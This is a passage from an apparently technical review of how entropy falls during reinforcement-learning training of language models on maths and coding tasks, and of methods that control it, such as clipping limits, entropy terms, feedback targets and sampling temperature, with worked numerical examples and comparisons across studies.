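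Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* that the entropy change caused by a token has the opposite sign to the token's advantage if the token's probability is above a threshold. The threshold is a weighted geometric mean of the other tokens' probabilities, with weights that depend on how much probability each of them gains or loses. If the other tokens' probabilities change in proportion to their size, the threshold in the example is 0.16 for X, which has probability 0.7, and 0.53 for Z, which has probability 0.1. Rewarding X therefore lowers entropy, and rewarding Z raises it. A similar theorem covers complete answers.

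Cui and colleagues' derivation treats every token's score as a separate parameter, whereas a neural network computes all scores from shared weights. Li and colleagues drop that assumption, but their theorems cover one token or one answer at a time, while a real update combines thousands. The threshold also depends on probability changes that are known only after the update.

The condition about likelihood matters because, when only X is correct, penalising the unlikely tokens Y and Z accounts for about 70% of the fall in entropy, although their advantages are negative. Li and colleagues argue that such cases are not typical of language models. When they trained Qwen3-4B-Base, the average log-likelihood of sampled answers was well above the threshold for all three kinds of algorithm they tried, though many individual answers could still have been below it.

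*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an experiment that supports the rule. Jin, Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 maths problems. Ordinary GRPO reduced entropy to 0.018 nats. Entropy was 0.015 nats when they used only tokens with zero or positive advantages, and 0.88 nats when they used only tokens with zero or negative advantages.

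In GRPO, rewarding correct answers lowers entropy and penalising wrong ones raises it. These effects don't cancel, even though advantages average zero within each group. Li and colleagues found that the model was consistently more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, and higher confidence makes the effect on entropy larger, so entropy falls overall. The process also reinforces itself, because an answer that becomes more likely appears in more groups and gets rewarded more often.

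Some causes of falling entropy have little to do with which answers are right. When PPO limits a token's probability to 1.2 times its old value per batch, a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, but a token at 0.9 can rise freely, because 1.2 times 0.9 is more than 1. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, this upper limit lowers entropy even if the rewards are random, while the lower limit raises it. Changing the limits is one of several remedies for entropy collapse.

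Jin and colleagues also found that entropy was 0.118 nats with one update per batch and 0.018 nats with four, and that it tended to be lower when the training problems were less varied. An engineer can therefore change how much a model explores by changing the batch settings or the data, without changing the settings meant to control exploration.

### A formula that predicts the ceiling

Cui and colleagues also fitted a formula that connects entropy with accuracy on validation problems:

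R = −a × exp(H) + b.

Here R is accuracy, H is the average entropy per token, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and dataset. Suppose a is 20 percentage points and b is 60. Accuracy is then 27% at an entropy of 0.5 nats and 38% at 0.1. At zero entropy it reaches b − a, or 40%, the highest accuracy the formula allows.

The experiments used 11 base models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, LLaMA and DeepSeek-Math families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained on mathematics and programming problems. These runs had no entropy term or KL penalty. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800, both figures were above 93%. The fitted curves described the results closely, and three algorithms gave the same curve for Qwen2.5-7B.

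If the formula holds, an engineer can estimate the final result early. Cui and colleagues fitted the constants for Qwen2.5 models on the first 36 training steps and used them to predict the results of the next 200. The typical error was 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming, or 0.5 and 1.9 for the last step alone. The constants also changed smoothly with model size within the Qwen2.5 family, so results from small models could help forecast the result for a larger one. An engineer could stop a run whose predicted ceiling is too low and use the computing for something else.

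Good predictions don't show that falling entropy causes the improvement. Entropy and accuracy both change quickly at first and then flatten, and a smooth formula can usually relate two such curves, whatever the connection between them. A fair test would compare the forecast with a simpler one, such as extending the accuracy curve without using entropy.

The exponential form is also hard to verify at low entropies. Jin and colleagues' model started with an entropy of about 0.37 nats. Between 0.37 and zero, exp(H) departs from a straight line by less than 5% of its total change over that range, so a linear formula would fit almost as well. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) derives the same form mathematically, but under restrictive conditions, including that the model is fully trained and earns the maximum expected reward.

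Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the relation may not be universal, since studies with other models or data from other sources found different entropy patterns. They also limit it to runs in which nothing is done to keep entropy from falling, so the ceiling is a forecast of what happens without such intervention.

### Better performance without lower entropy

Jin and colleagues measured the model's entropy before training and used that value as a target. Whenever entropy fell below the target, a feedback rule switched on an entropy term. Entropy dropped sharply at first, then recovered and fluctuated around the target, while accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems kept rising. Without the rule, accuracy levelled off early.

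Before training, the model solved 20.4% of attempts on five sets of maths problems. Training with the feedback rule raised this to 45.4%, with entropy at 0.31 nats, while ordinary GRPO raised it to 45.0%, with entropy at 0.018 nats. The 0.4-point difference is too small to show that higher entropy is better. But the feedback rule's result does show that a model can make most of the usual gain while keeping most of its entropy.

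They also calculated rank correlations between entropy and performance. A value of −1 would mean that lower entropy always goes with higher performance, as Cui and colleagues' formula implies for average accuracy:

| Benchmark | Correlation with average accuracy | Correlation with pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| MATH500 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| AMC 2023 | −0.13 | 0.59 |
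| Minerva | −0.15 | 0.57 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −0.89 | −0.19 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 0.63 | −0.32 |

Only LiveCodeBench comes close to −1, and the training data contained no programming problems. On the five maths benchmarks, entropy is a weak predictor of average accuracy, but models with higher entropy tended to solve more problems within 64 attempts.

The disagreement with Cui and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because they make no claim about runs with entropy control, and many of Jin and colleagues' runs had some form of it. Both findings can be true if ordinary training lowers entropy while raising accuracy, but other kinds of training can do one without the other. Li and colleagues' analysis is consistent with this. Training on a correct answer raises accuracy and usually lowers entropy, but the effect on entropy depends on how likely the answer was,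 and wrong answers in the same batch can offset it. If so, the early forecast is still useful for a run without intervention, but the ceiling it predicts isn't a property of the model.

### Does entropy measure useful exploration?

Average entropy counts every token equally, whether the token determines the solution method or only the wording. A model that chooses between two methods with equal probability at the start of a 1,000-token answer, and is certain about everything else, has an average entropy of 0.0007 nats per token. A model that always uses the same method but picks between two equally likely synonyms at every tenth token has an average entropy of 0.069 nats per token, a hundred times higher, even though it explores nothing that could affect whether the answer is correct.

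Jin and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between entropy and the diversity of a model's answers, and found that entropy collapse occurs alongside overconfidence. After GRPO training, the model gave higher probabilities to both its correct and its wrong answers, and the gap between the two narrowed. A negative entropy coefficient, which speeds up the collapse, worsened the overconfidence, while a positive one reduced it.

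Diversity in a model's outputs may not be useful. Jin and colleagues did one training run with only positive advantages and another with only negative advantages. The resulting models differed in entropy by a factor of 60, but their average accuracy on the maths problems was almost the same, at 42.3% and 42.7%. With 64 attempts per problem, the high-entropy model solved more maths problems (73.5% against 67.7%) but did worse on programming and instruction-following (44.3% against 52.5%).

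An entropy close to zero is therefore a good warning sign that the model's answers have become nearly identical. Above that level, an engineer can't tell from entropy alone whether the model is trying different methods or only different words. A more direct check is to count the distinct final answers, as Song and colleagues did for their bonus, or to measure pass@k, though both require sampling many answers to each problem.

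### New abilities or more reliable old ones

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. They used pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The result can depend on k. For example, a model might solve one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 2% before training, then 80% and 0% afterwards. Its accuracy on a single attempt would rise from 6% to 40%, but its pass@256 would fall from nearly 100% to 50%.

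They found this pattern in Qwen2.5 and LLaMA models on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts (k). On the Minerva maths problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. In one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, steadily fell.

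High pass@k scores in mathematics can come from lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Programming problems showed the same pattern, and they are almost impossible to guess because an answer must pass a series of tests.

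The trained model's solutions were also ones the base model was likely to write. Yue and colleagues checked this on only two AIME problems, with 16 answers from each model, so it is much weaker evidence than the pass@k curves. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions did better than its base model at every number of attempts tested.

Changing the algorithm, the group size or the KL penalty did not remove the effect. Six RLVR algorithms gave similar results. Sampling 32 answers per question instead of 8 improved pass@k slightly. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left single-attempt accuracy about the same but made pass@128 much lower, even though the penalty keeps the model closer to the starting model, whose answers are varied.

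Yue and colleagues also tested whether lost entropy explains the result. They raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so they concluded that low entropy is only part of the explanation. The test is limited, however, because a higher temperature also makes bad tokens more likely and cannot restore a method that training has made almost impossible. Keeping entropy up during training might have preserved that method.

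Cui and colleagues take this view. They agree that a ceiling exists if entropy runs out, but attribute it to how entropy falls in language models rather than to a basic limit of reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues report that controlling entropy during training raised pass@32 on AIME 2025 by half compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. This result supports Cui and colleagues' view, but it compares two trained models, so it doesn't show that the entropy-controlled model can solve more problems than its base model.

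In Jin and colleagues' results, the base model solved 68.4% of the maths problems with 64 attempts at each, averaged over the five sets. The model trained with one update per batch solved 74.4%, and the model trained with four solved 71.3%. On AIME 2025, the one-update model solved 15 of the 30 problems, against 10 for the base model. The training data contained no programming or instruction-following tasks. The one-update model was still slightly ahead on programming, with 33% against 30%, but the base model led on instruction-following, with 80% against 73%.

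These figures show that a trained model can still be ahead of its base model after 64 attempts. They don't refute Yue and colleagues, because the base model might overtake it after a few hundred. Any cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, since even random tokens would produce a correct answer given enough attempts. For someone who can check only a few answers, the trained model is better in both studies.

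In training, the number of attempts that matters is closer to the group size. If the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, it will probably solve it at least once at k = 1,024, but a group of eight attempts will almost always contain only wrong answers and produce no update. RLVR can therefore fail to teach a solution that the base model can write. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training could take a model beyond what its base can do. One of the programming models they tested had trained for only 832 steps.

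## Methods for controlling entropy in language-model training

Training usually lowers a language model's entropy because the rewarded answers tend to be those the model already gives high probability. The oldest countermeasure is an entropy term with a fixed coefficient. Many recent RLVR systems leave it out because a coefficient that works in one setup can fail in another.

### A fixed entropy coefficient

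Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy Regularization*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO at several entropy coefficients, once on easy school maths (GSM8K) and once on hard competition problems from AIME and AMC. A larger coefficient raised test accuracy and lengthened the answers on the hard problems, but lowered accuracy on the easy ones. At a coefficient of 0.1, accuracy dropped suddenly on both datasets while the answers became much longer. In this failure, known as entropy explosion, entropy rises so far that the model's output becomes close to random.

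The size of the vocabulary helps to explain why the change can be so abrupt. Suppose one token earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. The policy that maximises reward plus α times entropy then picks the rewarded token with these probabilities:

| Entropy coefficient α | 4 possible tokens | 100,000 possible tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | over 99.99% | 99.98% |
| 0.08 | over 99.99% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 99.99% | 18% |
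| 0.2 | 98% | 0.15% |

All these coefficients are harmless with four tokens, but with 100,000, doubling the coefficient from 0.05 to 0.1 turns a policy that is almost always right into one that is mostly wrong. Real training differs from this example because one reward covers a whole answer and the run ends before the policy reaches its optimum, so it is a coincidence that 0.1 causes trouble in both cases. The example still fits Shen's finding, cited by Li and colleagues, that entropy terms work well when there are few possible actions but have only a marginal effect on language models.

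A tuned fixed coefficient can still help. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, it raised the average accuracy of the larger Qwen3-8B-Base on four maths benchmarks from 46.0% to 48.8%. But most datasets contain both easy and hard questions, and hard questions become easier as the model learns, so a single coefficient cannot suit every question throughout training.

### Changing which updates get through

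DAPO, a training method from Yu and colleagues (2025), raises GRPO's upper limit on a token's probability from 1.2 to 1.28 times its old value and leaves the lower limit at 0.8. A token's probability can then rise from 0.01 to 0.0128 in one batch, instead of to 0.012. If it reaches the limit in every batch, it passes 0.5 after 16 batches instead of 22.

Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, counted clipped tokens during the first ten steps of a GRPO run and found that clipping mostly affects unlikely tokens. Rewarding an unlikely token raises entropy, so raising the upper clipping limit allows more of these increases. Loosening the lower limit has the opposite effect, because training can then make unlikely tokens in wrong answers even less likely. In their experiments, loosening the lower limit made entropy collapse faster.

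Cui and colleagues, whose covariance formula relates entropy changes to advantages, proposed two remedies that act on only a few tokens. Both multiply how far each token's log-probability lies above the batch average by how far its advantage does. Tokens with large products contribute most to the fall in entropy. Clip-Cov leaves some of these tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to them. When Zhang and colleagues tested Clip-Cov, they set the share of tokens left out to 0.02%.

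Hao and colleagues object that these remedies use only some of the quantities that determine how entropy changes. Their estimate uses four: whether clipping blocks the token, its advantage, its probability, and the entropy at that point in the text. Across three models, this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.61 to 0.72 with the measured change in entropy, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 for the covariance formula. The formula did much better in the earlier test on saved versions of a model, perhaps because errors on individual tokens cancel over many steps.

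STEER reduces the weight of tokens in training according to their predicted effect on entropy. A token with no predicted effect keeps a weight of 1, one with half the largest effect in the batch gets 0.84, and the one with the largest effect gets 0.7. The method slows both rises and falls in entropy and has no target entropy level. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, STEER averaged 48.6% on six maths benchmarks over two runs, compared with 44.2% for GRPO.

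Another group of methods gives larger advantages to tokens at high-entropy positions. Hao and colleagues show that this can backfire, because a larger advantage speeds up the change in entropy, whether entropy is rising or falling. In their runs, once entropy had begun to fall, two such methods made it fall faster than plain GRPO did.

Another experiment used almost no clipping, with an upper limit of 6 and a lower limit of 0.01. GRPO's entropy tended to collapse, yet its average accuracy was 44.9%, slightly higher than with normal clipping. With an entropy term, entropy rose rapidly and accuracy was 46.0%. STEER kept entropy steady and reached 48.5%. Judging by the entropy curves alone, an engineer would have expected the first two runs to do badly.

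### Rounding errors that reverse the trend

Clipping limits can also fail because of the number format used to store probabilities. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, found that common training software rounds the model's outputs to bfloat16, a 16-bit format with between two and three significant digits. Between 4 and 8, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.031 apart.

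Suppose a token's probability rises from 0.0099 to 0.01247, a factor of 1.26, which is within DAPO's upper limit of 1.28. Their logarithms are −4.615 and −4.384. Rounding changes these to −4.625 and −4.375, which differ by 0.25, or a factor of 1.284, so the program wrongly treats the token as over the limit.

Petrenko and colleagues found that rounding made tokens reach the upper limit more often and the lower limit less often, which works against DAPO's higher upper limit. Rounding changed the outcome for fewer than 0.1% of tokens. They removed it and also switched training from bfloat16 to float16, which has three more bits of precision. Float16 also brought the generation program's probabilities closer to the training program's.

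With both changes, entropy rose rapidly instead of collapsing as it had before, in DAPO training of Qwen3-8B on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent completes everyday tasks by writing code that controls simulated apps. Each entropy curve is the average of three runs.

The evidence for the reversal is stronger than the explanation for it. Petrenko and colleagues prove that rounding inflates the ratio between new and old probabilities on average, but for a token with a probability near 0.01, their formula gives an inflation of less than 0.01%, which seems too small to matter by itself. They suggest that numerical precision may have caused some of the collapses reported in earlier publications. An engineer who copies DAPO's published limits could therefore see entropy fall or rise depending on a default setting in a software library.

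### Rules that aim at a target entropy

An engineer can instead specify a target entropy, as in Soft Actor-Critic, and let a feedback rule adjust the strength of the intervention. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) uses a target of 0.2 nats. According to Zhang and colleagues, its rule prevents entropy from falling below the target during training. Because the target is a floor, the rule makes no correction while entropy is above it.

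EntroPIC, which Kai Yang and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses proportional-integral control, a method from engineering. According to Li and colleagues, it multiplies the influence of correct answers by 1 + a and that of wrong answers by 1 − a, where a depends on entropy. If entropy is too low, a is negative, so the model learns less from correct answers, which usually lower entropy, and more from wrong ones, which usually raise it.

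A proportional controller reacts to the current error, and an integral controller to the sum of past errors. Suppose entropy has been 0.1 below its target for ten steps, the proportional gain is 1 and the integral gain is 0.1. The proportional part contributes −0.1 to a. The past errors add up to −1, so the integral part contributes another −0.1. This makes a equal to −0.2, so correct answers count 0.8 times as much as usual and wrong ones 1.2 times. The integral part is needed because ordinary training keeps lowering entropy. With proportional control alone, the correction would vanish as soon as entropy reached the target, so entropy would settle below it.

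A target in nats has a drawback. Zhang and colleagues found that initial entropy varies greatly with the base model, the training data and the sampling temperature. A floor of 0.2 allows a large fall if the model starts at 0.5, but it lies above the starting point of a model that begins at 0.15. Their method, adaptive entropy regularisation (AER), therefore measures entropy at the first training step and sets the target to a fraction of it, by default 0.4. The rule for the coefficient α is:

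- If entropy is below the target, add 0.005 to α.
- If entropy is above the target, subtract 0.005, but never go below zero.

Suppose the initial entropy is 0.50 nats, so the target is 0.20, and α is 0.010. If measured entropy is 0.17, α rises to 0.015. If entropy then recovers to 0.22 at the next step, α returns to 0.010. α changes by the same amount whatever the size of the error, so an entropy of 0.199 would also have raised it to 0.015. Starting from zero, α would reach 0.1 after 20 consecutive steps below the target. Fixed coefficients of that size caused entropy explosion, although AER applies α to only some of the questions.

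AER gives the full entropy coefficient, α, to questions that the model never answers correctly and none to questions that it solves in at least 20% of attempts. With eight answers per question, a question with one correct answer gets 0.375α, and one with two or more gets zero. When all eight answers are wrong, GRPO by itself provides no learning signal, so the entropy term is the only influence on training for that question. It makes the model's answers more varied until one happens to be right.

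These are the results for Qwen3-8B-Base, averaged over four maths benchmarks:

| Method | Accuracy per attempt (pass@1) | Solved within 32 attempts (pass@32) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 46.0% | 66.0% |
| GRPO with DAPO's upper limit | 51.3% | 74.5% |
| Clip-Cov | 55.0% | 75.2% |
| AER | 55.4% | 76.0% |

AER clearly beats plain GRPO, but its lead of 0.4 points over Clip-Cov is too small to show which is better. Zhang and colleagues do not report how much results vary between training runs. For each method, they also picked the saved version that scored best on AIME 2025, one of the four benchmarks.

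The choice of target, set as a fraction of the initial entropy, mattered little. All the fractions tested from 0.2 to 1.0 averaged between 54.1% and 55.4%, with the best result at 0.4. Even a target 20% above the initial entropy averaged 53.1%. The similarity of these results is a better reason to trust a preset target than the peak at 0.4, which could be partly luck.

The ablation by Zhang and colleagues makes the feedback rule's contribution harder to judge. Restricting the entropy term to hard questions, without a target, gave an average of 53.7%. Using the target and feedback rule without that restriction gave 53.5%. The four scores behind the 53.5% average are identical to those from a version that still gave harder questions a larger coefficient, so the ablation may not have fully separated the target and feedback rule from the emphasis on hard questions.

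AER was also used with the same settings to train Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B-Base on another dataset, DAPO-Math-17k. AER learned faster at first and stayed ahead of GRPO with DAPO's upper limit throughout. Its final level was higher than plain GRPO's or about the same. This is encouraging for an engineer who wants to set the fraction in advance, although both models are from the Qwen family and both datasets contain maths.

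### When a feedback rule misses its target

Petrenko and colleagues used the initial entropy as the target and tested two ways of reaching it. ADAPO adjusts DAPO's upper clipping limit. It multiplies the permitted increase, initially 28%, by 1.05 when entropy is below the target and by 0.95 when entropy is above it. The permitted increase must stay between 20% and 32%, so ADAPO can reach the maximum in three steps.

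REPO instead changes the advantage of each token according to its probability. It needs only the probability of the token the model wrote, whereas an ordinary entropy term needs the probabilities of all tokens in the vocabulary at every position, which takes a lot of memory. In REPO-R, the variant tested most, a rewarded token with a probability of 0.01 counts up to 1.23 times as much as usual, and a penalised one as little as 0.77 times as much. The weight of a token with a probability of 0.9 hardly changes. A feedback rule doubles or halves the strength of this correction, and can reverse it when entropy is too high.

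These are the results for Qwen3-32B, with three runs per method. RLOO is an algorithm similar to GRPO that makes only one update per batch, and here it had no entropy control:

| Method | AppWorld: tasks completed | AppWorld: change in entropy | AIME 2024: accuracy | AIME 2024: change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 67% | −57% | 51% | +40% |
| DAPO | 73% | +298% | 43% | +519% |
| ADAPO | 78% | +102% | 46% | +198% |
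| REPO-R | 73% | +7% | 49% | +117% |
| RLOO | 77% | −36% | 53% | +28% |

A perfect rule would leave entropy unchanged. Under REPO-R, entropy stayed close to its initial value on AppWorld but more than doubled on AIME, where it almost tripled under ADAPO. ADAPO could not have kept entropy constant on AIME by changing the upper limit alone, because it cannot set that limit below 20%, GRPO's normal value, and entropy rose by 40% even under GRPO. A feedback rule can reach its target only if the setting it adjusts has enough influence on entropy.

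The effect of higher entropy also differed between the two tasks. On AppWorld, every method that ended with more entropy than GRPO completed more tasks. On AIME, the methods that raised entropy most had the lowest accuracy. Petrenko and colleagues suspect that Qwen3's earlier training had already covered AIME-style problems thoroughly, so there was little left to explore. They also limited answers to 4,096 tokens, which may penalise a model whose reasoning digresses.

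Keeping entropy up may help a model learn from later training. When a smaller model trained on AIME was trained further on AppWorld, the version trained with GRPO learned much less than those trained with DAPO or REPO-R.

RLOO's results suggest a simpler remedy than any of these rules. Making one update per batch gave the highest accuracy on AIME and nearly the highest on AppWorld. However, it is slower, because the model must generate new answers after every update, which makes it harder to run generation and training in parallel.

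### Sampling temperature

An engineer can also change the sampling temperature, which divides the token scores when the model writes its answers. Lowering it from 1 to 0.6 changes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.86, 0.11 and 0.03, and reduces entropy from 0.80 to 0.48 nats. The rarest token then appears only a third as often, so training has fewer chances to reward it.

The Skywork developers compared temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0 with all other settings equal. At 0.6, entropy either started very low or fell to near zero within about 100 steps, despite an entropy target of 0.2, and learning slowed and later stalled. At 1.0, entropy still fell eventually, but the model learned more early on.

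Too high a temperature produces nonsense. If a model at a temperature of 1 gives 99% of the probability to one sensible token and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over 100,000 others, raising the temperature to 1.2 increases the others' combined share to 13%. In a long answer, the model would then write an unsuitable token every few words.

*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports how entropy developed at three training temperatures:

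| Temperature | Entropy at the start | Entropy later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | about 0.15 | below 0.2 throughout |
| 0.85 | about 0.26 | rises to about 0.38 |
| 1.0 | about 0.4 | falls to about 0.22 |

The temperature determined the initial entropy, but an engineer could not have predicted from it whether entropy would then rise or fall. After several trials, the developers recommend a temperature that keeps entropy around 0.3, measured after applying the temperature. An engineer can follow this advice only after observing at least part of a run.

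*Enhancing Efficiency and Exploration in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) adjusts the temperature during training to hold entropy at the level of the first batch, then adds an annealing phase that begins at a chosen step. This keeps the sampled answers varied, but it can hide a loss of variety in the model itself. If training doubles the differences between token scores, doubling the temperature restores the original probabilities exactly. Entropy measured at the adjusted temperature stays the same, but anyone who later uses the model at a temperature of 1 will get much less varied answers.

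Other schedules change the temperature within a single answer. *Let it Calm* (2025) proposes exploring more early in an answer and less towards the end. A model's entropy tends to fall as the answer gets longer, because the text already written restricts what can follow. In one of the paper's experiments, branching into several continuations early in an answer gave more accurate majority votes than branching late.

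*Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR* (2025) switches between two temperatures according to the entropy at each token. The threshold for switching is a quantile of the entropies of recent tokens, so roughly the same share of tokens counts as uncertain even after entropy has fallen everywhere. The engineer has to choose both temperatures, the quantile and the number of recent tokens used to compute it.

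### Choosing which answers to learn from

Li and colleagues' method, Entrocraft, controls entropy by filtering the model's answers. Training on correct answers usually lowers entropy, while training on wrong ones usually raises it. The engineer sets a target range, and each update uses only wrong answers when entropy is below the range, only correct answers when it is above, and both when it is within. For example, if six of eight answers are correct and entropy is too low, the model learns only from the two wrong answers. The filter can bring entropy to its target within a few steps.

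On Qwen3-4B-Base, Entrocraft raised average accuracy over GRPO by about 6 points. Comparing this gain with those in other studies shows how much the results depend on who did the test. The table gives the change in average accuracy relative to plain GRPO, in percentage points:

| Method | Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Hao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Li and colleagues, Qwen3-4B |
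|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy term | not given | +2.9 | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| DAPO's upper limit | +1.4 | +5.3 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Clip-Cov | +6.2 | +9.0 | +1.5 | +1.0 |
| The study's own method | +7.2 | +9.4 | +4.4 | about +6 |

In every column, the developers' own method ranks first. Clip-Cov gained 6.2 points in one study and 1.0 in another with the same base model. The two studies used different training data and benchmarks, and Zhang and colleagues reported the best saved version of each model, whereas Li and colleagues reported the last. Researchers also tend to know their own method better than its rivals, which they often run with the settings from the original publication. EntroPIC scored slightly below plain GRPO in Li and colleagues' comparison, which may be due to its settings as much as its design.

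In each column that covers all three older methods, Clip-Cov did best, followed by DAPO's upper limit and then the entropy term. This order does not hold in general. When Li and colleagues added the same methods to GSPO, a variant of GRPO, the entropy term scored highest (47.5%), followed by GSPO alone (47.4%), Clip-Cov (47.2%) and DAPO's upper limit (46.7%). Hao and colleagues also tried Clip-Cov with GRPO on the larger Qwen2.5-14B, where it scored 1.7 points below plain GRPO.

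### A schedule for the target

Because Entrocraft follows its target closely, Li and colleagues could compare target schedules. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on up to 400,000 samples. One run kept the target at 0.5 nats. The other two lowered the target range from 0.6–0.7 to 0.1–0.2, one linearly and the other along a cosine curve.

With the fixed target, training became unstable after about 200,000 samples. Entropy fluctuated sharply and performance dropped. Both decaying schedules remained stable and kept improving up to 400,000 samples, and the linear one did slightly better.

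Li and colleagues attribute the instability to a shortage of wrong answers. If 95% of the model's attempts are correct, a group of eight contains 0.4 wrong answers on average, so the model has very little to learn from in the steps meant to raise entropy. Lowering the entropy target makes these steps less frequent. The researchers also found that higher fixed targets caused more instability, which grew worse over time.

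In the long runs, accuracy on AIME 2025 developed as follows, with Entrocraft using the linear schedule:

| Training samples | GRPO | DAPO's upper limit | Clip-Cov | Entrocraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.9% | 9.6% | 10.9% | 13.1% |
| 200,000 | 10.1% | 12.3% | 12.5% | 14.2% |
| 300,000 | 9.6% | 12.8% | 14.2% | 14.8% |
| 400,000 | 9.4% | 13.6% | 15.0% | 16.2% |

GRPO did not improve over the last 300,000 samples, while all three remedies did. Entrocraft finished first, but its lead over the other two shrank after the first 100,000 samples. From then on it gained 3.1 points, compared with 4.1 for Clip-Cov and 4.0 for DAPO's upper limit. Its final lead over Clip-Cov is about a third of one problem out of 30.

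The evidence for precise control is stronger on MATH-500, a set of 500 easier problems. Between 300,000 and 400,000 samples, Clip-Cov's accuracy fell from 79.7% to 77.5%, after its entropy had risen sharply, while Entrocraft's rose from 79.3% to 79.9%.

The comparison doesn't prove that the target has to change, because the decaying schedules also had a lower average target (about 0.4) than the fixed schedule (0.5). A fixed target of 0.2 or 0.3 might have remained stable too. The shortage of wrong answers is also a particular problem for methods that raise entropy by learning from them. AER's entropy term doesn't depend on wrong answers in the same way, though it too acts only on questions that the model often gets wrong.

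Feedback thus replaces a preset coefficient with a preset target, and in long runs the target seems to need a schedule too. Still, results in Zhang and colleagues' experiments changed little over a fivefold range of targets, and a target expressed as a fraction of initial entropy adapts to a new model or dataset. But a decaying target, like an epsilon schedule, requires the engineer to know how long the run will be. If a run planned for 400,000 samples stops at 200,000, the linear schedule leaves the target at about 0.4 nats, and the model finishes with more randomness than intended. If the run continues past 400,000, the engineer has to decide whether to hold the target at its final level or raise it again.

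Li and colleagues tested only three schedule shapes, mainly on one 4-billion-parameter model, and used only single-turn maths problems. They expect entropy to be harder to control in multi-turn tasks and in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

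## Whether a setting carries over to longer runs and more capable agents

The final training run of a large model is usually too expensive to repeat, so engineers choose its settings using smaller pilot runs. They could use a pilot to forecast how well the large run will score with a given setting, or to predict which of several settings will be best. An engineer who wants to fix an entropy coefficient or a sampling temperature in advance needs the second prediction, which is harder because the order of two settings can reverse as training continues.

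### What changes between the pilot and the large run

| Difference | Why a copied setting may act differently |
|---|---|
| More capable model | The model may be nearly certain where the pilot model hesitated, so the same temperature produces less variety |
| Initial entropy | The same target in nats can be a large cut for one model and an increase for another |
| Task difficulty | A larger entropy coefficient helped on hard maths problems and did harm on easy ones |
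| Longer episodes | A fixed amount of randomness per step adds up over more steps |
| Longer run | A schedule may end too early, and a fixed entropy target that was stable at first may stop being so |
| Tools | One changed word in a command can change everything the agent sees afterwards |

These differences interact. Difficulty, for example, depends on the model as well as the questions. Suppose the pilot model solves a typical question in half its attempts. About 99% of its eight-answer groups will contain both correct and wrong answers. If the larger model solves the same question in 98% of its attempts, only about 15% of its groups will be mixed. The rewards in the other 85% give GRPO no learning signal, but an ordinary entropy term still acts on those groups, so it has more influence relative to the rewards even at the same coefficient.

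### The same rate over a longer answer

Suppose a model has a 1% chance at every token of writing something other than its most likely choice, independently of what happened at other tokens:

| Length of the answer | Average number of departures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000 tokens | 10 | 99.996% |
| 10,000 tokens | 100 | practically 100% |

Every row uses the same setting per token, but the amount of exploration per answer differs. To average one departure in a 10,000-token answer, the engineer would have to lower the rate to 0.01%. If there is only one alternative at each token, this would reduce entropy per token from 0.056 to 0.001 nats. If one departure per answer were the right amount, an entropy target copied from the short task would be about 55 times too high.

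A longer task may not need a lower rate of departures from the model's usual choices, because many departures change only the wording, and after others the model returns to its usual solution a few words later. Suppose the model departs once every 100 tokens on average, and one departure in 100 leads to a different method. Then about 1% of 100-token answers contain a new method, compared with about 63% of 10,000-token answers. But if one departure in 100 is instead a mistake that the model never corrects, about 63% of the long answers contain such a mistake. Whether the longer task needs a lower rate depends on how common each kind of departure is and how well the model detects its own errors.

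### Forecasting a language-model run from its first half

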